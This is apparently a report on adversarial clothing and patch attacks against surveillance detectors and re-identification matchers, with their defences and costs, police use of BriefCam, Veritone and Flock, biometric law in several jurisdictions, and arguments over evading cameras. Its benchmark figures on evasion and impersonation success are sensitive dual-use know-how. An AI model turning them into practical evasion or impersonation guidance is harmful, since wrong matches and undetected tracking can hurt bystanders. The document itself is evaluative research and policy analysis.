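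Yan and colleagues call 1.5 metres far range for surveillance. A camera on a three-metre ceiling is rarely that close to anybody, so their test covers almost none of the positions in which such a camera would film a customer. Their success in offices and corridors shows little more than that a printed pattern can hide somebody near a lens.

### From lost frames to a lost person

*Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro, 2026) reviews this literature as it applies to working surveillance systems, which follow people over time and may combine ordinary and thermal cameras. A pattern that hides someone from a detector in one frame can have little practical effect if the system detects the person again a moment later, so even a reliable effect in single frames may not keep somebody out of an index.

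#### Time

The test from the approaching car is one of the few that measured how long detection failed. Cao and colleagues drove at about 7 km/h towards a person with the pattern, recording 30 frames a second. They measured the longest unbroken period in which the detector, YOLOv4-tiny, put no box on the person. With their pattern, this lasted 69 frames, or 2.3 seconds, and ended at the moment of contact. With three older patterns, including the 2019 one, it lasted 0.40, 0.30 and 0.17 seconds.

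The car needs about ten seconds to cover 20 metres at that speed. The longest spell therefore took up less than a quarter of the approach, and the detector must have found the person just before the spell began. A system that needs only one detection would have indexed the person whichever of the four patterns was used.

A system that averages scores over a person's time in view could do worse, because a pattern that keeps the score slightly below the threshold in every frame also keeps the average below it. How much single-frame results overstate the effect therefore depends on the software's rule for accepting a track, which makers seldom publish.

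Some attacks target tracking, causing the software to lose a person's track or swap the tracks of two people. Dela Cruz and colleagues consider this closer to real surveillance harm than a missing detection box. In Avigilon's patent, the camera normally sends the server one cropped image per track. If a track jumped from one person to another, that image might show only the second person, and the first could have no entry even though the detector had found both.

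#### Viewpoints

*Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing* (2025) reports that researchers usually compute detection-evading clothing patterns for single frames and a narrow range of viewpoints. The clothing's performance "degrades rapidly" when the wearer moves, the fabric folds or the camera is at a different height. A shopping centre's cameras may film the same visitor from the front, from behind and from above.

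If a garment kept its wearer out of the index at any one camera 80 percent of the time, independently of the other cameras, the chance of passing ten cameras without leaving an entry would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. On average, two of the ten cameras would index the wearer. The garment would therefore probably fail a thief who wants to leave no trace, but an operator trying to reconstruct the route would also struggle, with about two sightings instead of ten.

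#### Thermal cameras, light and lenses

Thermal cameras record heat, so a print that changes only the colours of a shirt should have little effect on them. Many sites use such cameras at night, alone or paired with ordinary ones. But *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing* (2025) reports a success rate above 80 percent in several real surveillance settings for a garment meant to work against both visible-light and infrared cameras. Dela Cruz and colleagues conclude that testing with ordinary cameras alone can overstate or understate the risk.

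In the filmed part of the 2025 defence benchmark, the patterns also became less effective as the light grew stronger, and Bagley and colleagues saw sudden jumps in their results that distance and angle did not explain. Cameras differ in their lenses and in how they process colour and sharpness, and the 2026 review describes the performance of physical attacks as highly sensitive to the camera.

Dela Cruz and colleagues arrange possible tests in five stages:

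1. digital tests on a single model
2. printed patterns in a laboratory, at short range
3. changes of distance and camera
4. effects on tracking over many frames
5. visible and thermal cameras together

Most papers cover only the early stages. Among the filmed tests in the table, those at 2 to 9 metres partly cover the third stage, and the one filmed from the car covers a little of the fourth.

### Attacks on matching

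A different kind of pattern changes the feature vector without preventing detection. The system still detects the person, crops the image and stores an entry, but the entry's vector is far from the vectors of the person's other sightings.

Claudel, Guo and Xing (2026), in *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations*, tested this at Cranfield University in England, with support from Bedfordshire Police. They computed patterns against the small network OSNet, then tried them on ResNet-50, which has a different design and was not used in the computation. Both networks had been trained on Market-1501, the Beijing campus images. The table shows the search mAP with different patches pasted onto the query picture.

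| Patch on the query | OSNet (known) | ResNet-50 (unknown) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 72 |
| Random noise | 75 | 68 |
| Computed pattern | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Natural-looking pattern | 5 | 43 |

The computed pattern worked as well on the unknown network as on the known one, a very different result from the detector tests by Bagley and colleagues. Two networks trained on the same images may have learned to rely on similar clues, so the result is weaker evidence about a product trained on a company's own pictures. Making the pattern look natural again greatly reduced its effect, and patterns a third of the size left mAP at 60 percent. The tests used pictures rather than people in front of cameras.

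The set-up also differs from a real search because Claudel and colleagues altered the query and compared it with ordinary pictures of the same person. Somebody who wore the pattern on a walk through a building would wear it in every crop. According to the study, the pattern draws nearly all of the network's attention away from the rest of the picture. The wearer's crops might then resemble each other more closely than usual, and a search using one good crop could find the wearer along the whole route. This is the first thing to check before applying the 0.4 percent figure to a camera network, but the experiment doesn't test it.

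An operator can recover from a wrong match more easily than from a missed detection, because a crop of the person still exists. A filter for "person" at that camera and time should list the crop, and an attribute search may find it if the pattern hasn't affected its attribute labels. The supplier can also run a different matcher over the crops.

A wrong match can harm other people, which a missed detection usually can't. Claudel and colleagues also computed patterns to make one person look like another chosen person. An attempt counted as successful if the similarity to the target passed a set limit, which happened in 54 percent of attempts against ResNet-50 and 27 percent against FaceNet, a face recognition network. An operator who looks at the thumbnail will often see that it shows somebody else, but an automatic alert has no such check and could send a guard after the wrong person.

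### Defences and their costs

Most defences try to find the pattern in the image and blank it out before the detector runs. In the 2025 benchmark, Zheng, Sun and colleagues compared nine of these on the same 11 detectors. The best, NutNet, raised average precision for people from 30.7 to 76.5 percent and was also among the fastest. PAD came second with 76.1 percent but needed about 30 seconds per image. PAD would take 30 hours to check fifteen minutes of footage from four exit cameras, sampled at one frame per second.

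PAD had a worse problem in the filmed test, where it tended to mistake people for patterns and remove them. In a shopping centre, a defence with this fault would leave visitors in ordinary clothes out of the index, and the search would miss people it could find before the defence was installed.

*PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2026) presents a lighter defence for the small computers that often sit in or near cameras. It runs on the main processor while the graphics chip runs the detector. With YOLOv4 on Inria, the 2019 pattern reduced the score from 100 to 14.28 percent, and the defence brought it back to 92.86 percent. The last two scores are almost exactly 2 and 13 out of 14, so the test may have been very small. The defence took 0.33 seconds per image on a powerful laptop and 1.38 seconds on the smallest device. Checking one frame per second from each of 100 cameras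 would require about 33 such laptops. Rechecking the four exit cameras would take one laptop about 20 minutes.

Defences can also do badly on unfamiliar scenes. Cao and colleagues tested PAD against their own pattern on KITTI, a set of street images from Germany. The share of images containing a person with no box rose from 38 percent without PAD to 51 percent with it. NAPGuard, which detects the patterns, scored 99 percent on Inria but between 43 and 58 percent on four sets of street images. The people in those street images are small, as they are in much surveillance video.

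More varied training helps defences: retraining three of them on the benchmark's 94 patterns raised average precision by 15 points on average. The gains were uneven for two kinds of pattern left out of the training. The defence SAC rose from 4 to 71 percent on one of them, while Ad-YOLO rose only from 18 to 22 percent.

An attacker who knows the defence can also compute a pattern to defeat it. Zheng, Sun and colleagues found that such patterns easily got past SAC, but PAD held up well. *Certified* defences have a mathematical guarantee against such attacks, but only for patterns within a stated number and size. ObjectSeeker, a certified defence, raised YOLOv3's average precision from 32 to 69 percent with one pattern per person, compared with 87 percent for the uncertified NutNet. ObjectSeeker's computing time also grows exponentially with the number of patterns it has to allow for.

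No single method works for every sensor, distance and kind of pattern, so Dela Cruz and colleagues recommend combining several partial ones. A system can look for tracks that break off suspiciously, or for places where the thermal camera shows a person and the ordinary camera doesn't. A less demanding option for appearance search is to store low-scoring boxes, which would keep many people in the index whose detections were only partly suppressed. Motion search should still list the moment the wearer walked past.

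### Testing a complete product

No published study appears to have tested adversarial patterns on a complete commercial appearance-search system, including its cameras, index and operator. The closest test is in the Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review*, in which a reviewer set an Imou consumer camera to send an alert whenever it detected a human, then walked past it in ordinary clothes and in several garments sold as protection against recognition software. This tested only the alerts of a single home camera, so it could not show what a search across a network of cameras would have returned.

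A full test would need volunteers to walk the same route past the same cameras once in their own clothes, once in a garment with a computed pattern, and once in a garment with a random print. The third walk is needed to separate the effect of the computed pattern from that of any bold print. Testers would record when each person passed each camera and check every pass against the index.

The testers would have to measure separately the share of passes that left no index entry and the share of indexed passes that the search failed to return, whether the query was an example image, a set of attributes or a sentence. If they reported only the final list of thumbnails, a supplier would not know whether to improve the detector or the matcher. They should also record the longest time each volunteer spent in view without a box, and how many strangers the search returned.

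Operators need to be tested separately, by giving them a volunteer's picture and perhaps ten minutes, then measuring how much of the volunteer's route they can reconstruct and whether they notice that part of it is missing. Some should have only appearance search and others should have motion search too, since the difference in their results would show how much of the missing route a trained operator can recover with motion search.

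With only 30 passes, the true miss rate could be as high as 10 percent even if the cameras index the volunteer every time. Ten volunteers passing ten cameras make 100 passes but not 100 independent results, because a garment that fails on one camera will often fail on the next. The report would also have to give the software version and thresholds, because a pattern's effect depends so heavily on the particular detector that the next update could change the result in either direction.

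A customer could do most of this with a few staff after closing time. However, usually only the manufacturer can see how many people the camera detected but did not accept as people.

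## Who is searched for, and what the law covers

Makers of appearance search often advertise it for finding lost children, but most of the use that outsiders have been able to examine is police work. There is much better evidence on how much video the police have to watch than on how many cases they have solved with a search.

### Police, shops and universities

The most detailed information comes from France. In November 2023 the investigative website Disclose reported that French police had been using BriefCam, including its face recognition, illegally and in secret since 2015. The interior ministry then asked three inspectorates to investigate. The inspectors wrote in *Usage de logiciels d'analyse vidéo* (Duthe, Girault and colleagues, 2024) that the police had bought the software because they could no longer watch all the video they seized, and gave four examples.

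| Case | Video | Time needed to watch it |
|---|---|---|
| Mohamed Merah, a terrorist, 2012 | 10,000 hours | A year and a half for one investigator, with help from the forensic service |
| Riots in one municipality, June 2023 | About 26,000 hours | More than 1,000 days |
| Disappearance of a girl named Lina, September 2023 | More than 350 hours, from 20 cameras | Three investigators for three days, then one person for seven weeks |
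| Child abuse images found in suspects' homes | More than 12,000 hours | Investigation still open in February 2024 |

Reviewing the video in Lina's case took roughly one working hour per hour of footage, which is far too slow when a missing person may be in danger. But the investigators in her case and Merah's worked without analysis software, so these cases show why the police want a faster method but are not evidence of how well one works.

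With BriefCam, an officer can filter recordings by clothing, colour, silhouette, bag, mask or hat, and direction of travel. The inspectors thought that face recognition was of little interest to the police because people who commit serious crimes usually hide their faces, which is also a good argument for searching by clothes. The search depends on detecting moving objects, and a camera that itself turns or moves disrupts this detection. French towns increasingly choose such cameras for their streets.

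The national police paid about €700,000 for 32 licences. The gendarmerie, the military force that polices most of rural France, paid €587,000 for its first 37. By February 2024, 57 licences still worked. Officers seldom used them, mainly because few of their colleagues knew the software existed. Those who used it said it saved a remarkable amount of time, and some said that without it they would give up searching video systematically in less serious cases.

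The inspectors could not count the searches because BriefCam deletes its usage log after 365 days and the log doesn't record which functions an officer used. They had to rely on what officers remembered and chose to tell them.

In the United States, the best-documented example is Veritone Track. According to MIT Technology Review's *How a new type of AI is helping police* (2025), it had 400 customers, including state and local police departments and universities, and federal prosecutors began using it in August 2024. Investigators can add video from body cameras, drones, YouTube and members of the public. Veritone's chief executive, Ryan Steelberg, said that several current court cases included video evidence from Track but that he couldn't name them.

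StateScoop, a news site about American state government, reported that Veritone also advertises Track for finding missing people, such as victims of human trafficking. Jon Gacek, who runs the company's public-sector business, pointed to property crime, where many estimates put the share of cases police solve below 10 percent. That low rate leaves plenty of room for improvement, but it doesn't measure what Track contributes.

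There is even less evidence from shops and campuses. Flock Safety markets FreeForm to retail security teams as well as the police, and quotes a user who could narrow 6,000 car results to three with one click. In August 2026 a Flock executive credited the company with helping to locate and arrest a man suspected of raping a child, but did not explain whether a plate reader, a search for people or something else had found him. Such cases may well be common, but judging the benefit would also require counting the searches that failed and checking whether the police would have found the person anyway.

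### Avoiding the bans on face recognition

Steelberg described Track as a response to legal limits, asking how the company could help to identify criminals "if we're not allowed to track people's faces". Laws in Montana and Maine sharply limit when police can use face recognition, and San Francisco and Oakland ban it almost completely. Track sorts people by body size, gender, hair, clothing, shoes and accessories, so it gives police in those places another way to follow someone. The Marshall Project (2025), a criminal justice news organisation, also described this kind of analysis as a way for police departments to get round the rules.

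Gacek replied that Track is a "culling tool" that helps investigators find the important parts of videos, not a system for general surveillance. At the time it worked only on recordings, although Steelberg expected a live-video version in less than a year. A spokesperson said the software uses skin tone to tell people apart but does not let users search by it.

Nathan Wessler, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, objected that police might now comb through video that didn't interest them before because it showed few faces. The French officers who would otherwise skip the video in minor cases described much the same effect as an advantage. Whether it is an advantage depends largely on the offence. Few people would object to a quicker search for a violent robber, but the time saved also makes it practical to trace somebody who dropped litter.

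The evidence shows that Veritone deliberately built Track so that it could get round bans on face recognition, but MIT Technology Review could not establish whether any police force was using it in a place with such a ban.

### Loitering, protests and ethnicity

The records on Flock are more specific, because the company's system logs every search and American public-records laws let journalists obtain some of the logs. In the searches for people that 404 Media reviewed, officers typed descriptions such as "person on skateboard" and "heavy-set male with a black and white hat". Some searches mentioned race or signs of political affiliation, and some covered many hundreds of cameras.

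Flock described its safeguards in April 2026 in *Understanding Flock's Testing and Development Program* (Thomas, 2026). According to Thomas, the software returns nothing for searches that contain certain racial slurs, sexual innuendo or a person's name. If a search touches on speech, religion or assembly, the software shows a warning and refers the search to a superior if the officer goes ahead. Thomas also writes that searches for religious symbols should return no results. The rules, as he describes them, would stop a slur but not an ordinary word for somebody's race.

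The post was a response to complaints about a demonstration in Dunwoody, Georgia. A Flock employee had searched for "Star of David", which the software blocked, and "Cowboy hat", which it allowed. Flock had also shown a camera at a Jewish community centre during a demonstration. The company said that the city had given permission and that staff had viewed the camera only once, but it promised to hold future demonstrations in more public places, such as retail car parks.

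In September 2026 The Intercept, an American news site, published logs from the police in Plano, a small town in Illinois. Biddle (2026), in *Cops Are Using Flock to Spy on People*, found more than 1,200 searches under "Curfew/Loitering/Vagrancy Violations", a reason officers can pick from Flock's menu. Many were for number plates, but some were for people on foot. Police in Norcross, Georgia, more than 600 miles from Plano, made one from a phone on 31 January that reached 6,098 camera networks. Officers in LaGrange, Georgia, searched more than 15,000 networks because somebody had been "lingering at a stop sign around midnight last night". Most of the entries had no case number.

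More than 17,000 cameras were searched for a suspicious person at the site of a planned protest. A spokesperson for the Tennessee Bureau of Investigation told The Intercept that the search came from a state intelligence centre that the bureau runs jointly with another department. That department did not immediately reply to The Intercept, and Flock did not respond.

Biddle calls the figure of 1,200 a tiny fraction of the national total, but it may count the same search many times. A search that reaches thousands of networks probably leaves an entry in the log of each one, as the search from Norcross did in Plano, so adding up the logs of many towns would count it repeatedly. The figure also doesn't separate people on foot from cars, so it can't show how often police searched for a loiterer by appearance. It does show that officers search very large networks over matters that would hardly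 have justified sending a colleague to collect a tape.

Searches by ethnicity and at protests are better documented for vehicles than for people. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, obtained logs showing hundreds of license plate searches between June 2024 and October 2025 in which officers gave "roma" or an ethnic slur as part of the reason. In many of them, officers named no suspected crime, and apparently none of the agencies whose systems were searched had flagged them. EFF separately counted at least 38 protest-related plate searches by police in Tulsa, Oklahoma, including searches connected with a demonstration against deportation raids and another in support of Mahmoud Khalil, a pro-Palestinian activist.

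Those cases involved no appearance search, but they bear on one of its main safeguards. Flock stresses that it logs every search permanently and that agencies can audit the logs, but this helps only if someone reads them. The slurs were in the logs for more than a year before an outside group pointed them out.

Flock announced further changes in August 2026, in response to abuses by some police officers. Fortune (2026) reported that cities could now block outside searches connected with immigration. The block relies on the stated purpose of a search, so it has less effect on an officer who chooses a different reason from the menu.

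### A route without a name

An appearance search needs neither a name nor a visible face, so it can reconstruct the movements of anyone the detector has found, not only suspects. A bank card, a car or an employee access card can later link a name to the whole route.

Wessler argued that if someone wears the same boots, coat and backpack every day in winter, following them across many recordings is "pretty equivalent to face recognition". The comparison is fair for that person but too strong for most others, because a coat may last a season while a face lasts for decades, and thousands of people own the same coat. Matching also becomes much less accurate when people change outfits.

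Over several weeks, the accuracy of a search depends heavily on how regular a person's habits are. In the earlier example of a shopping centre, a thirty-day search of 100 cameras returned about 450 false matches. Suppose a woman who always wears the same coat walks past two of those cameras every day on her way to work. Even if the search finds all 60 sightings of her, they make up only about 12 percent of the results. An operator who has noticed her habit can limit the search to those two cameras, which cuts the false matches to about nine and raises her share of the results to 87 percent. Searching by clothing is therefore a good way to watch somebody whose routine the searcher already knows, such as a former wife or a colleague, but a poor way to find a stranger somewhere in a city over a month.

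People who own few clothes are also easier to follow. If a homeless man wears the same coat day and night, the software can match him by it all week, and the loitering searches in Illinois suggest that police are also more likely to look for people like him.

Clothes are an unreliable way to identify someone, which helps the person sought avoid being found but puts other people at risk. Marketplace's *Police use new AI tool that can identify someone without facial features* (2025) notes that false matches by face recognition have repeatedly led police to arrest innocent people. A match by coat and build is weaker evidence than a match by face, and officers who trust it as much will make more of these mistaken arrests. Checking the face in the thumbnail will often prevent them, but not when the person is masked or facing away from the camera, which is when appearance search is most useful.

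A search can only cover the period for which the system keeps its data. Flock says it deletes data after 30 days by default. Some French systems keep recordings for much less time, such as 72 hours at the main railway station in Toulouse. A short retention period limits what a stalker or an overzealous officer can reconstruct, but also what a detective can find if a family reports someone missing on the fourth day.

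Flock is also developing searches that depend less on appearance. Journalists at WIRED rebuilt part of its police interface in 2026 and found an AI-powered watch list alongside the free-text search, as well as warnings to officers about possible mistakes, according to TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered*. WIRED also reported on OS Investigate, a tool that lets police search for people by their movements, without a number plate, name or crime to start from (Constantin, 2026, *Flock’s new AI tool lets police search people by movement*). The tool works from driving habits, and Flock was still testing it in August 2026 (Bonk, 2026, *Flock is testing a new AI tool that tracks and identifies people*). If a police force combined searches by movement and appearance, a change of coat would matter much less, because the car would link days when the person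 wore different clothes.

### Whether clothes and build count as biometric data

Many of the strictest privacy rules apply to *biometric data*, roughly measurements of a person's body or behaviour that can identify them. This includes a fingerprint but not a yellow raincoat. Appearance search falls between these cases because a single feature vector may reflect both clothing and body shape.

#### United States

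No federal law governed police use of face recognition when Marketplace reported on Track in June 2025, so the rules varied by state and city. Many of them define the technology as identifying people by their faces. San Francisco's 2019 ordinance, for instance, restricts city departments' use of software that helps identify someone from their face, and does not cover a search by coat and trousers. Oakland later extended its ban to other kinds of biometric surveillance, which makes a search that relies on body shape or gait harder to defend there.

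Wessler says that the term "biometric data" in such laws is far from clearly defined. It generally refers to traits that don't change, such as faces, gait and fingerprints, and excludes clothing, but body size is harder to classify. Veritone says Track uses no biometric data, even though its features include height and body size.

Illinois has the best-known biometric privacy law for private companies, the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. A company must inform people and get their written consent before collecting their biometric identifiers, and people can sue if it doesn't. The Act defines biometric identifiers as retina or iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry. It excludes photographs and physical descriptions such as height, weight and hair colour. A shop in Chicago that searches only by clothing and build therefore has a strong argument that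 the Act doesn't apply.

The argument is much weaker if the product also uses faces, as Avigilon's does according to its owner's advertising. A court would then have to decide whether a face vector is a scan of face geometry, whatever the function is called. The Act doesn't cover state and local government, so it doesn't restrict searches by the police themselves.

#### European Union

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), any information about an identifiable person is personal data, whether or not it is biometric. That normally includes a recognisable crop and the vector linked to it, so a shopping centre must have a lawful basis for its index, tell visitors about it and limit how long it keeps the data. A separate directive sets the rules for the police.

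The GDPR forbids processing biometric data to identify a person uniquely unless an exception applies. Data are biometric if they come from specific technical processing, relate to a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, and allow or confirm unique identification. Computing a feature vector easily meets the first condition. It is doubtful that a coat counts as a physical, physiological or behavioural characteristic, but build and gait do.

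The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, illustrated the third part with an example in its 2020 guidelines on video devices. A shop may use software that sorts passers-by by age and sex to choose an advertisement. If the software keeps no template that singles anyone out, the stricter rules don't apply. They do apply if the system stores templates of visitors' physical characteristics to recognise the same people at another screen, even though nobody learns their names. On this reading, a shopping centre can't avoid the rules just by not learning the name of the girl in the raincoat.

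The example relies on physical characteristics, so a supplier could still argue that its software matches clothes instead. This defence gets weaker as the products improve, because training a network to recognise people after a change of outfit pushes it towards using body shape, which the legal definition covers. An advertisement that promises to find someone after they have changed clothes is therefore evidence that the product processes biometric data.

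The AI Act, an EU regulation in force since August 2024, adds rules for particular uses. Its definition of biometric data does not require that the data uniquely identify a person. But it defines *biometric identification* as recognising human features to establish who somebody is by comparing their data with a database. Its introductory text lists body shape, gait and posture among those features.

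A search for the lost girl may well fall outside the definition, because it compares one unknown child with other unknown children and doesn't establish anyone's identity. A search that starts with an employee's photograph from the access-card system and returns that employee's route comes much closer to meeting it. Whether the same software meets the definition could therefore depend on where the query image came from.

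Since 2 February 2025 the EU AI Act has banned the police from using live biometric identification in public places, with exceptions that include searching for missing people and for suspects in certain serious crimes. It also bans systems that sort people by biometric data to deduce their race, political opinions or religion, although police may filter some lawfully acquired images.

Biometric identification in recorded video is legal but *high-risk*, so it must meet requirements for testing, documentation and human oversight. Police generally need approval from a judge or an administrative authority to use it to look for a suspect. These rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest, so a buyer should check the current text before relying on either date.

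#### France

In *Utilisation de BriefCam et d'autres logiciels d'analyse vidéo* (2024), the French data protection authority, the CNIL, examines how police use a product with appearance search. Under the rules it sets out, criminal investigators may use software to search recordings for a person who fits a description, but only if a magistrate approves each case. Analysing people live in the street was generally forbidden, except to compile statistics or as part of a temporary experiment at large events, which was then due to end in March 2025.

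The police had not followed the rules for recorded video. The CNIL's *Décision MED-2024-150 du 15 novembre 2024* (2024) found that the national police had used BriefCam for eight years before sending the regulator the required declaration, and for nearly nine before sending an assessment of the risks to people's rights. The ministry did not class the software as an investigative tool under the relevant decree until 2023, so the CNIL thought it likely that officers had also not properly followed the rule requiring a magistrate's approval for each use. The inspectorates gave a milder account, finding that the police had used BriefCam only on recordings and only in criminal investigations, and had obtained the video itself under a magistrate's control.

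Both inquiries learned of a single use of face recognition, which was illegal, by the gendarmerie after the riots of summer 2023. Officers told the CNIL that the function worked more like appearance similarity, since it was less effective than the police's official face-recognition system and could start from a photograph of somebody's back. The CNIL was not persuaded, because a ministry document seemed to show that officers had used it as face recognition to find an individual in a video. The CNIL ordered the ministry to make sure nobody could use the function again.

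BriefCam had a separate function called "Similitudes d'apparence" (appearance similarities), which used a photograph to look for a similar silhouette. The CNIL's inspectors could not examine it because the gendarmerie had removed the equipment in March 2024, two months before they visited. The decision therefore doesn't settle whether matching by appearance is biometric. This matters because biometric processing is forbidden in principle, while other analysis of recordings is not. The CNIL made the ministry responsible for ensuring that its software doesn't rely on biometric data. To do that, the ministry would have to know what the supplier's network has learned to use, and the supplier may not know this precisely.

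The regulator also checked eight towns and sent formal notices to six. Town police may run a search when criminal investigators formally request it, but not on their own initiative. The inspectorates had described a looser practice in which investigators sometimes asked a town's camera operators to check whether a recording was worth seizing, and the operators might use their own analysis software for this.

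The inspectors recommended that the national police lift its suspension of BriefCam at once, and that both the police and the gendarmerie keep the software until a state-built replacement, Système V, was ready. The gendarmerie had suspended BriefCam on 17 November 2023. According to a government answer in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, it uninstalled the software and had still not brought it back after completing the paperwork in October 2024.

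#### United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept the EU's definition of biometric data in its Data Protection Act 2018, so the same doubts about build and clothing arise there. The government has proposed a new law for the police, and on 4 December 2025 a minister announced a consultation that would ask whether the rules should cover "biometric, inferential, and object recognition" tools, according to Parallel Parliament's *Biometrics, Facial Recognition and Similar Technologies in Law Enforcement* (2025). A search for a man with a red rucksack could count as inferential or object recognition even if it isn't biometric, which would avoid most of the argument over definitions.

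The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) ran until 12 February 2026 and promised a response within 12 weeks. The ministry's plans, described in its *Options assessment*, include a single new body for oversight and regulation, which could also advise the police. William Webster, the commissioner who oversees police use of biometrics and surveillance cameras, welcomed the plan. In *Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation*, Webster (2026) called it a "once-in-a-generation opportunity" and asked for a regulatory system that would put principles such as necessity into practice.

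JUSTICE (2026), a law reform charity, wants the law to define its scope by what a tool does, covering any tool that law enforcement uses to identify, classify, match, monitor, profile or infer information about people. Appearance search would fall under "match" and attribute search under "classify", so nobody would need to decide whether clothing or body shape is biometric. JUSTICE would also include other public bodies that enforce the law, such as local councils and the tax authority. A law limited to law enforcement would still leave guards in a privately owned shopping centre under general data protection law, even when they use the same software as the police.

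## Arguments for and against making the search fail

There are three main ways to stop an appearance search. Someone can wear a pattern that defeats person detection. The operator or manufacturer can switch off the search or the person classification it depends on. A law or contract can forbid the search but leave the equipment in place. Any of these could prevent a control-room employee from following his former wife, but could also prevent a colleague from finding a missing girl in a yellow raincoat.

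| | A person defeats detection | The operator or maker switches it off | A law or contract forbids it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The wearer | The site's owner, its administrator or the supplier | A parliament, a court or the customer |
| Who gains protection | The wearer, where the pattern works | Everyone on that site | Everyone the rule covers, sometimes only against the police |
| Who can check | Hardly anyone | Anyone with access to the settings | An auditor with access to settings and logs |
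| What is lost | Entries for one person, and perhaps alarms | All searches on the site | The forbidden searches |

Evasion is the only option that needs nobody else's cooperation, but the wearer cannot see the index and so never learns whether the garment worked. This matters most to the people with the best reasons to hide. In the earlier example, a garment that worked 80 percent of the time still left about two sightings on a route past ten cameras. Such an incomplete record may satisfy a shopper who dislikes the idea of being followed, but the former wife needs there to be no sightings, because her former husband could learn from a single thumbnail that she was there.

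### The case for individual resistance

Supporters of evasion argue that cameras film people without their consent, that people have no realistic way to opt out, and that oversight of the operators is weak. If all this is true, they conclude, people may protect themselves as long as they do little harm to others.

*The Fantasy of Opting Out* supports the first two claims by describing an ordinary woman's day in a city. Before lunch, cameras film her in the lift, at the cash machine, outside shops and on the train. Brunton and Nissenbaum accept that data collection in democracies is still voluntary in theory, but argue that people who refuse it lose access to credit, insurance and much of ordinary commerce. The argument is stronger for cameras than for most of their examples, because she could give up her loyalty card but can't get to work without crossing a street.

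Defenders of the cameras can reply that nobody consents individually to speed limits either, and that an elected council decides for everyone. This reply is fair if the council knew what it was buying, but a council may not know. Berkeley's Police Accountability Board, which advises the Californian city on policing, found in its *Police Accountability Board Recommendations to Council* (2026) that the police department's reports on its planned Flock systems had left out important contract terms. The reply also doesn't apply to privately owned shopping centres, where visitors have no vote on the cameras.

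Opting out is awkward even where the law provides for it. The GDPR lets people object to some uses of their data, but an appearance index has no names. To find and delete a visitor's entries, the shopping centre would need a picture of the visitor and would have to run the search that the visitor objects to. *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Albert, Penney and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar problem at Clearview AI, a face recognition company that collected pictures from the internet. Anyone who wanted to opt out had to send the company an image of their government identification.

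The claim about weak oversight fits the American police networks where ethnic slurs in the search logs went unchallenged until an outside group found them. It would apply much less to a shopping centre that deleted its index every night and had an outsider read its logs.

#### Obfuscation

Brunton and Nissenbaum recommend *obfuscation*, which means producing misleading data so that the real data become harder to use. Their examples include a browser extension that sends fake search requests and a textile pattern that makes software detect many faces. Hiding from a person detector removes a signal instead of adding misleading ones. Their argument about unequal power still applies, because the operator knows a great deal about visitors, who know almost nothing about the operator. Their practical advice transfers less well. Decoy entries in an appearance index would make someone wearing such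 a pattern harder to find, but they would also fill the results when an operator searches for a lost child.

Critics of their book doubt that obfuscation can do much. *Privacy's Trust Gap*, a review in the Yale Law Journal, calls it "at most a second-best kind of privacy", behind rules and good design. *Hiding in Plain Sight*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, says the book overstates the need for obfuscation and understates its costs. In an essay on the website of the IEET, a technology ethics institute, the writer David Brin says nobody has given him a good example of hiding restraining the powerful. These criticisms are about hiding as a strategy for a whole society, but a woman hiding from one dangerous man doesn't need it to reform anything.

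#### Protection from outside the system

In *POTs*, Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues (2018) give a more formal argument. They define *protective optimization technologies* as tools that people affected by a system use to change its effects without the provider's help. The existing examples they list include printed glasses and a scarf that interfere with face recognition.

In their model, a provider chooses its settings θ to serve its own interests and its estimate of the public benefit. With a perfect knowledge of the true benefit B, it would choose θ°. With its actual estimate, it chooses θ*. The difference is

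ΔB = B(θ*) − B(θ°)

A negative ΔB is a harm that the provider leaves others to bear. For a broad class of benefit functions, doubling a small error in the provider's estimate roughly quadruples this harm. A supplier of appearance search might count the solved thefts in its estimate and leave out the people who stay away from a demonstration. Even an accurate estimate wouldn't help if the provider had no reason to act on it. Kulynych and colleagues add that fairness between groups isn't enough, since a surveillance system that works equally well on every skin colour still takes away everyone's privacy.

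A protective technology can remove a harm, reduce it, shift it elsewhere or expose the provider's behaviour. Two experiments show how easily a harm shifts. In the first, researchers calculated which streets Leonia, New Jersey, should slow down so that the navigation app Waze would stop sending drivers through the town. Slowing selected streets by up to 75 percent would keep the traffic out until the average speed on the highway fell to 19 miles an hour, whereas if the town did nothing, the traffic would arrive once the speed fell to 31. However, residents' journeys would take longer, and the through traffic would probably move to another town.

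The second simulation was of a bank's automatic credit decisions. When volunteers took out and repaid ten carefully chosen loans, the bank wrongly refused nine fewer applicants with little money, but it also approved more loans that the borrowers would not repay.

Wearing a pattern to evade an appearance search can also shift harm to people who look like the wearer. The earlier one-day search returned ten true sightings and about 15 false matches. If the person sought had worn a pattern that evaded the search completely, only the false matches would remain, and a careless officer might stop one of those strangers. An operator can reduce this risk by checking each thumbnail, but the wearer cannot control whether that happens.

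Making the search fail seems less likely to expose the provider than open resistance, because a detector's maker can improve it in a routine update without the wearer or the public noticing. When people resist openly, the provider's reaction can reveal what it wants to protect.

#### What a defence defends

Security researchers usually treat a person who evades a camera as an attacker. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance*, a 2023 survey by Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues, calls such attacks a severe threat to the safety of surveillance systems. Albert and colleagues dispute the assumption behind this. They cite a programme by DARPA, the American military research agency, whose stated aim was machine learning that nobody could deceive, and ask who would be safe and from whom. They point out that a face recognition system cannot distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber.

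A better defence therefore works against both of them. According to the paper, it can also obstruct people who use attacks to investigate a system. Some attacks reveal whether a particular photograph was in the training data, which could help somebody sue a company that used their picture without permission. Others can show whether a credit model relies on race or sex.

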